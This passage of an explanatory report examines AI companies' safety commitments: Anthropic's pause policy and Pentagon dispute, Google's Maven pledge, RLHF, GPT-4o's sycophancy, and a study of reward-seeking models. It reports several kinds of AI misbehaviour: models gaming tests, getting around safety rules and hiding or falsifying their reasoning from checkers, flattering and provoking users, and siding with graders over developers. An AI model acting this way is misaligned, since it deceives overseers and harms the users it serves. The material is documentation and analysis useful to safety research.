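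This protects Anthropic from its shareholders better than OpenAI's original structure did, because nobody can buy control on the stock market, but it does much less to protect the mission from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. He adds that the Trust looks like a competent governance body but not like an AI safety body. OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023, and Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on some matters as well as the power to leave. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust would lose no money by voting for caution, because its share carries no claim on profits. It has not yet had a public fight with the company's management, so nobody knows how it would do.

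### From a promise to pause to a call for everyone to slow down

Anthropic's best-known commitment was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. A pause could make the company fall behind its competitors, but Anthropic made the promise without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

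In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It reasoned that if one careful company stopped while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The argument has some merit, but in Gan's main case the industry still gains some safety when one company slows down, and Anthropic must have known in 2023 that it had competitors. The change is a fairly clear case of a developer loosening a promise that could slow it down in order to keep up with competitors, as the motive premise predicts.

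The question arose again in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with the essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and proposed that independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and other laboratories. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the evaluators are the only part of this plan that Anthropic would carry out alone. In the filing, Anthropic also presents AI that helps to build better AI as the core of its business, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to build it.

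Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. As trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace both training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. He also said that business and political pressure would not set the pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026).

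This sounds stronger than the February policy, and a chief executive who says it to new shareholders gives them fair warning. But it doesn't specify what would trigger it, and it leaves Anthropic to judge how much confidence is enough. In a television interview the same day, Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now do 200. He suggested that Anthropic would hold it to 90 and spend the rest of the gain on building the model properly. That is a real sacrifice of speed, but 90 is still 50% faster than before. The nonprofit evaluator METR had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

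Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing fast to pay for them. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the case that they are motivated by money, but the pledge doesn't reduce the company's need for revenue.

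### Whether a careful company should join the race

Anthropic's founders feared a race to build powerful AI but joined it anyway. In 2023 the company argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so it is better for developers who care about safety to lead. It also argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them, and that a leading company can set an example that others copy and governments are more likely to listen to it. OpenAI had made much the same case in its 2018 charter.

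Critics reply that Anthropic's founding only added another competitor. In the 2013 race model, extra teams usually increase the danger, and Anthropic's founders were unusually well equipped to speed up AI development because they had helped build OpenAI's early language models. The two companies now push each other to move faster. Fortune described their rush to go public as a game of one-upmanship.

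How much Anthropic's founding sped up the race depends on whether someone else would soon have filled its place. If so, the race is little faster, and the only difference is that a more careful company holds that position. If few people could have done what the founders did, they brought dangerous systems closer. It is awkward for Anthropic to claim that it hardly affects the speed of the race but has a large influence on how others run it. The two claims are not strictly contradictory, though, because copying a safety policy costs a rival less than copying a supercomputer.

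There is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. It trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market, so the delay probably put Anthropic at a large commercial disadvantage. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also imitated Anthropic's scaling policy, publishing similar frameworks within eight months. A company that wasn't a leading AI developer would have struggled to have that influence.

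The argument's weakness is that it includes no condition under which a company should stop. Falling behind always means losing some influence, so there is always a reason to train the next model. OpenAI's charter had contained such a condition in its duty to assist a rival, and Anthropic's policy had contained one in its promise to pause. Both companies removed these commitments as they got closer to the point where they might have had to honor them.

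### Models that employees think nobody should release

The next test is already under way. In late November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. The internal models were far more powerful than any available to the public. One, a research version of Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

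The employees worry about control. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and as models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for whoever is checking. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

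Each company is holding back a product that customers would pay for, which is some evidence that it is putting caution ahead of revenue. But a company can profit from a model without selling it. If the surest way to win is to use AI to build better AI, a new model may be worth most to the laboratory that made it, and a company that keeps one inside gives up less than it seems to. Withholding a model also doesn't remove the danger, since unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A decision to delay training, or to restrict a model's use inside the company, would be much better evidence of caution.

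Anthropic's spokesperson made part of this point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had also publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Of these assurances, only Anthropic's delay was a sacrifice that a company had already made.

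## Google and Anthropic refuse military terms

The physicists who boycotted missile defence could withhold only their labour and good name, but a company that makes an AI system can withhold the system itself. Google did so in 2018, when it gave up a contract for software that analysed drone video. In 2026 Anthropic risked losing a contract by refusing to lift two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon found other suppliers both times. Google has since dropped its objection and sells AI to the military, while Anthropic has kept its position and is fighting the Pentagon in court.

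### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The software flagged vehicles, buildings, people and other objects in the footage for an analyst. Google supplied image-recognition tools and helped adapt them. The company described the work as "non-offensive", and the software itself fired nothing. But armies look for vehicles and people in drone footage partly to attack them, so finding them faster can speed up strikes.

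Most Google employees first heard about the contract in early 2018. A group of them sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About 3,100 employees had signed by the time the *New York Times* published the letter in April, and more than 4,000 eventually did. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

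A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles in which Google pledged not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that the company would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The contract Google gave up was worth only about $9 million to it, though leaked emails showed that managers hoped the business would grow to $250 million a year. The protesters also had more bargaining power than the missile defence boycotters, whom many others were eager to replace. In 2018 Google was competing for a small number of AI researchers and could not risk becoming a company they avoided.

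Maven continued without Google. Other contractors were already working on it, and in late 2019 the press reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company with long ties to the intelligence agencies, had taken over Google's part. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That year Palantir won a $480 million contract for its Maven software, and the Pentagon later raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. The use that Google's employees had feared came about, on a much larger scale than in 2018. The military didn't need Google for this, though nobody knows whether it would have happened sooner with Google's engineers.

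### Google drops its pledge

For a few years, the pledge cost Google business. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. In 2022 the Pentagon replaced that contract with one shared among several companies, including Google.

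On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This is the race argument again, made by a company that had done without weapons work for nearly seven years. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but rules out no type of product.

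In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI prototypes, and in December it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to the report, the contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

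Several hundred employees had asked Pichai to turn down the classified work. A similar protest had succeeded in 2018, but in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, so the staff knew that management was now willing to lose them. The pledge had always depended on the employees' bargaining power, because it was a page on Google's website and no customer, court or regulator could stop the company from editing it.

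### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic never objected to military work as such. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), the company worked closely with the US government. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month security review and built Claude Gov, a version for national security work that refuses fewer requests. In July 2025 it received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, like Google's.

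Anthropic's policy for military users let them do things that ordinary customers could not, such as run offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system itself identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon. Both limits were only terms of a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them because it could not see what the military typed into Claude.

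In the autumn of 2025, during talks with Anthropic about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to accept an "all lawful uses" term, which would let the military use Claude for anything the law allows, with no further limits from Anthropic. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write such a term into every contract for AI services. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

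Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account from Anthropic's side, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without limits, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would not need a product that was too dangerous to use. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

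### The arguments of the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's main argument was that an AI company's executives, whom nobody elected, should not be able to forbid an operation that the law allows. Congress makes the law, the president commands the armed forces, and voters can replace both. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

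Officials also worried about reliability. A language model is opaque even to its makers, and a supplier with strong moral views might train it to refuse certain orders, or to carry them out badly. The Pentagon might discover this in the middle of a battle. Michael added that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a recent operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but by then officials were unsure what else the company might object to.

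Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be disastrous. Anthropic has some authority on what its own product can do, and its argument allows that a better model might qualify later. Its objection to mass surveillance was more a matter of principle. Amodei wrote that AI makes surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". For instance, US agencies can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant. Until recently they had too few analysts to turn these records into a file on every citizen, but AI removes that obstacle.

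An "all lawful uses" term is weak because it forbids only what existing rules forbid. Legislators wrote some of those rules before the uses in question were possible, and others are policies that the Pentagon can change by itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

The Pentagon is right that companies should not run wars. But Anthropic stated its limits before any sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he was not coercing the military. The argument about democracy would be much stronger if every capable supplier imposed the same limits, because the companies would then be setting national policy. In February 2026 the other suppliers were not imposing them, and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's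 term.

### The blacklisting

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with the company. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

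The Treasury, the housing finance agency and the stock market regulator, which have no role in warfare, obeyed within days and cut off Claude. The Pentagon's own analysis came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March. Hegseth made the formal designations the next day, under two laws, and the department told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March Michael nonetheless emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

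Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under one of those laws must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the case went to Lin in San Francisco, who suspended the government's measures on 26 March and gave a final ruling on 27 August.

| Measure | What it ordered | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin struck it down |
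| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the older law (section 3252) | No Anthropic products in the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713) | No Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

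### The San Francisco ruling

Lin agreed that the Pentagon can buy its AI from whomever it likes. In her view, the government went much further by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The limits on Claude had been in place for two years, during which officials gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael then wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

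The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin thought the government's lawyers had undermined this claim by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect its moral views, whatever the contract said. In that case, accepting the Pentagon's term would not have spared the company the punishment, so the refusal alone could not explain it.

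Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the military has installed it, that the model does not change afterwards, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this and argued instead that AI is opaque in general, which applies equally to every other supplier. Lin also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and had broken the older procurement law, which is about sabotage by an "adversary". She granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of the claims.

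### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The second court was less sympathetic, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the litigation, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Fifteen outside groups then filed briefs for Anthropic, including 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One person, a fellow at a think tank close to Trump, filed one for the government.

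On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned mainly from the way Anthropic trains Claude. The company builds restrictions into the model and teaches it a set of values, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute about the recent operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Katsas thought this amply supported finding a national security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

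Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On the fairness claim, he held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and then a fair chance to object. The 2018 law lets an agency act before hearing from the supplier when there is an urgent national security need.

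Part of the disagreement between the courts comes from the wording of the two laws. The older one covers sabotage by an adversary, but the 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person", and it adds anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. That phrase could cover any company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives, or only conduct similar to the sabotage, malicious functions and data theft that the law also lists. The narrower reading seems more natural for a supplier that announces its restrictions and puts them in the contract, because a saboteur depends on the customer not knowing.

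Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. By Clearinghouse's account, her dissent concerned the definition of a supply chain risk, on which the designation depends. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects to the majority's reading of that definition, because it relied on a dictionary for key parts when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat. The law also allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the government had an obvious alternative, which was not to buy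 Claude if it didn't suit.

The majority's evidence about refusals is weaker than it sounds. The government's briefs in San Francisco relied on a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests about disease. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, Lin's finding that Anthropic can't access an installed model doesn't fully answer Katsas, because a model that nobody can alter may still refuse an order because of how it was trained, and tests before installation won't cover every order a commander might give.

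Katsas's reasoning bears on Yudkowsky's hope for a Friendly AI, a machine that would not do wrong merely because its owner told it to. Anthropic trains Claude towards something similar, with values such as respect for privacy and political freedom, and the majority treated that training as part of the danger. An army wants AI that is aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its owner says, and this army had the legal power to exclude a supplier that offered anything else.

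On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

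### OpenAI takes the contract

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2025 OpenAI accepted a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. On the night of 27 February 2026, hours after Trump's post about Anthropic, Sam Altman announced that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models on its classified networks.

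Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits and had written them into its agreement. OpenAI also ruled out important automated decisions about individuals, such as a social credit system. But the published part of the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. It barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so if the Pentagon loosened them later, the change would not apply to OpenAI's models. As further safeguards, the models would run only in the cloud, which makes it hard to put them inside a drone, and OpenAI would keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

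Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees that later leaked. Many of OpenAI's users and some of its staff were also unhappy, and within days Altman admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He then published an amendment in which the Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. The amendment also barred the Pentagon's intelligence agencies from using the models without a new agreement. The surveillance terms came close to what Anthropic had asked for.

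Contract documents from the same month suggest that the Pentagon wanted something different. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of the 2025 contract, which Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In it, the Pentagon asks for a special model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would turn down the military's requests as seldom as possible. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that they agreed to an expanded version of the contract under the same contract number.

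OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to that clause. OpenAI says the text was an early draft, and that it rejected the wording and the Pentagon took it out. But Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents he received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation after Biddle contacted OpenAI. It is unclear what OpenAI signed, but either way the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

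If OpenAI's account is true, it also shows that a supplier could refuse the Pentagon on a significant point and keep its contract. OpenAI refused in private, which fits Lin's conclusion that officials punished Anthropic for arguing in public. Suppliers may then find it safest to negotiate quietly, which would leave the public knowing less about what they have agreed to.

### What the refusal changed

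The Pentagon kept its access to capable AI. It had a replacement for Claude the same day, and within a few months Google had joined OpenAI and xAI on its classified networks. This is strong evidence that one supplier can replace another, much stronger than in the Maven case. The replacement was imperfect, though. Claude had been the only leading model on those networks, and the *Washington Post* reported in March that it was running in Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google had left. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the removal because the military could not stop using Claude immediately.

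Parts of the government also still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it for defensive use. Amodei had what Anthropic called constructive talks at the White House. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already deploying the model. A supplier with a much better product has some protection from being replaced and from its customer's anger. This supports Anthropic's old argument that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to have any influence, though it also means the military was still getting Anthropic's AI.

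Anthropic's refusal probably improved the terms that rivals obtained. OpenAI amended its contract after a public argument that would have been unlikely if Anthropic had quietly signed, and Google's reported contract mentions the same two uses. These clauses are weaker than Anthropic's, especially on weapons, and outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon follows them. But the Pentagon's own term included no such clauses, so the military replaced Anthropic on slightly worse terms than it had asked for, and the claim that a refusal changes nothing is a little too strong.

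The effect on public debate is easier to see. In 2018 the argument took place mostly inside one company, and before February few people outside the field knew that the Pentagon was asking AI companies for unrestricted use of their models. A week after the deadline, protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of Capitol Hill, and employees of OpenAI and Google went to court to support a competitor.

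Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Losses on that scale did not follow, partly because Lin suspended the measures within a month. The government pointed out in its defence that Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and in November the company completed a record stock market listing. The entire agreement was worth $200 million, a little more than one day's revenue at Anthropic's recent rate of sales.

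Anthropic took a serious risk by refusing, because in February Amodei could not have known that a judge would step in, and he stood to lose far more than one contract. Anthropic did gain some customers from the dispute (Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend), but a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to have taken that risk for them. The refusal is some of the best evidence against the motive premise from any leading developer, but it concerns only two narrow uses. Anthropic was content for Claude to help with intelligence and cyber attacks, and it asked the Pentagon only to refrain from building autonomous weapons with Claude for the time being, not to give them up.

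The next company to refuse may face worse consequences. Hegseth's designation under the 2018 law stands unless the full court overturns it, and the Pentagon can apply the same designation to any technology supplier whose restrictions worry it. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the computer industry's trade association, CCIA, calls the ruling troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors. A small company without a model like Mythos to offer, or the money for two lawsuits, would find it much harder to keep refusing.

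The designation also has effects beyond its legal scope. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk*, government lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Yet after the September ruling, lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

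## Safety research that companies adopted because it sold

Anthropic risked a lot of business when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but other safety work has brought companies business. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who were worried about misaligned AI developed this training method, and it later helped turn language models into products. If profit-seeking builders had no use for Friendly AI work, they would have ignored RLHF.

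### How people's choices train a system

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, which is easy for chess and hard for most of what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A designer can write a simple rule that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often find a way to score well without doing what the designer intended. The paper links this difficulty to the fear that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and one of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

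Their method only requires people to recognise good behaviour when they see it:

1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, which can mark far more attempts than any person could watch. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle continues.

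If the reward model gives two clips the scores a and b, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 means 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

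"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for a backflip. People had to keep comparing new clips during training, or the system could exploit mistakes in the reward model learned from their comparisons.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

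OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text on a web page, not to be helpful. When someone asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to fix this. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the answers it produced. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

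The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

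The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making a system safe. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a method with a low tax because they thought developers might not adopt one with a high tax. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. For customers the tax was in effect negative, because people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth of the size and therefore much cheaper to run.

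This supports Yudkowsky's point from 2003 that even a selfish builder needs a machine that does what its owner means. But InstructGPT was aligned mostly in this narrow sense. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and it produced less toxic text only when users asked it to be respectful. It produced about as much when they did not, and far more when they asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned it with the contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and OpenAI's customers. They warned that a customer might want a model that kept people on its platform as long as possible, even if those people wanted something else.

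Developers now use only parts of the 2022 recipe. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several successors that do without a separate reward model. One, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Developers also let AI models do some of the grading, and train on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check.

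Human ratings have become harder to rely on as models improve. *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, notes that pay for raters had risen within a few years from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for difficult questions. Aschenbrenner expected that even the best experts would soon be unable to judge the answers, and that companies would need a successor to RLHF just to sell their next models. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to fund research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, which is close to the problem that worried Yudkowsky.

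### The flattering chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. The updated model also encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. Sam Altman admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025).

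OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the model did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

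A *New York Times* investigation put more weight on commercial motives. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and learned that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when trials showed that users kept coming back (quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*). According to The Decoder, the newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. A list of cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. The April update can't explain all of the trouble, because Altman had been getting emails since March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the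 investigation.

RLHF worked as designed here, training the model to win approval. Approval is a good substitute for helpfulness when people can tell whether an answer helped them. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a flattering conversation may be worse off a month later, but the button records only the first reaction. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

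The profit motive probably helped to end the episode as well as cause it, because flattery crude enough to annoy people is bad for business. Companies can still profit from subtler flattery that keeps people talking, and users are unlikely to complain about it. OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when its measurements look good. Keeping that promise will hurt its business whenever the safer version of a model is also the less popular one.

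### Models that side with the grader

Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studies a fault that is much harder to notice, called reward-seeking. A model may learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards, and to do that instead of what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically.

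To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They took snapshots from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders rewarded one style of programming while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The documents for the other copy had the preferences reversed. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, each following its supposed grader, the grader mattered more to the model than the people did. (Simply telling the model what the grader wanted would have been less reliable, because models can recognise that sort of thing as a test.)

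Later training snapshots tended to side with the grader more. The results changed much less when the documents set other authorities against each other and left out the grader, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

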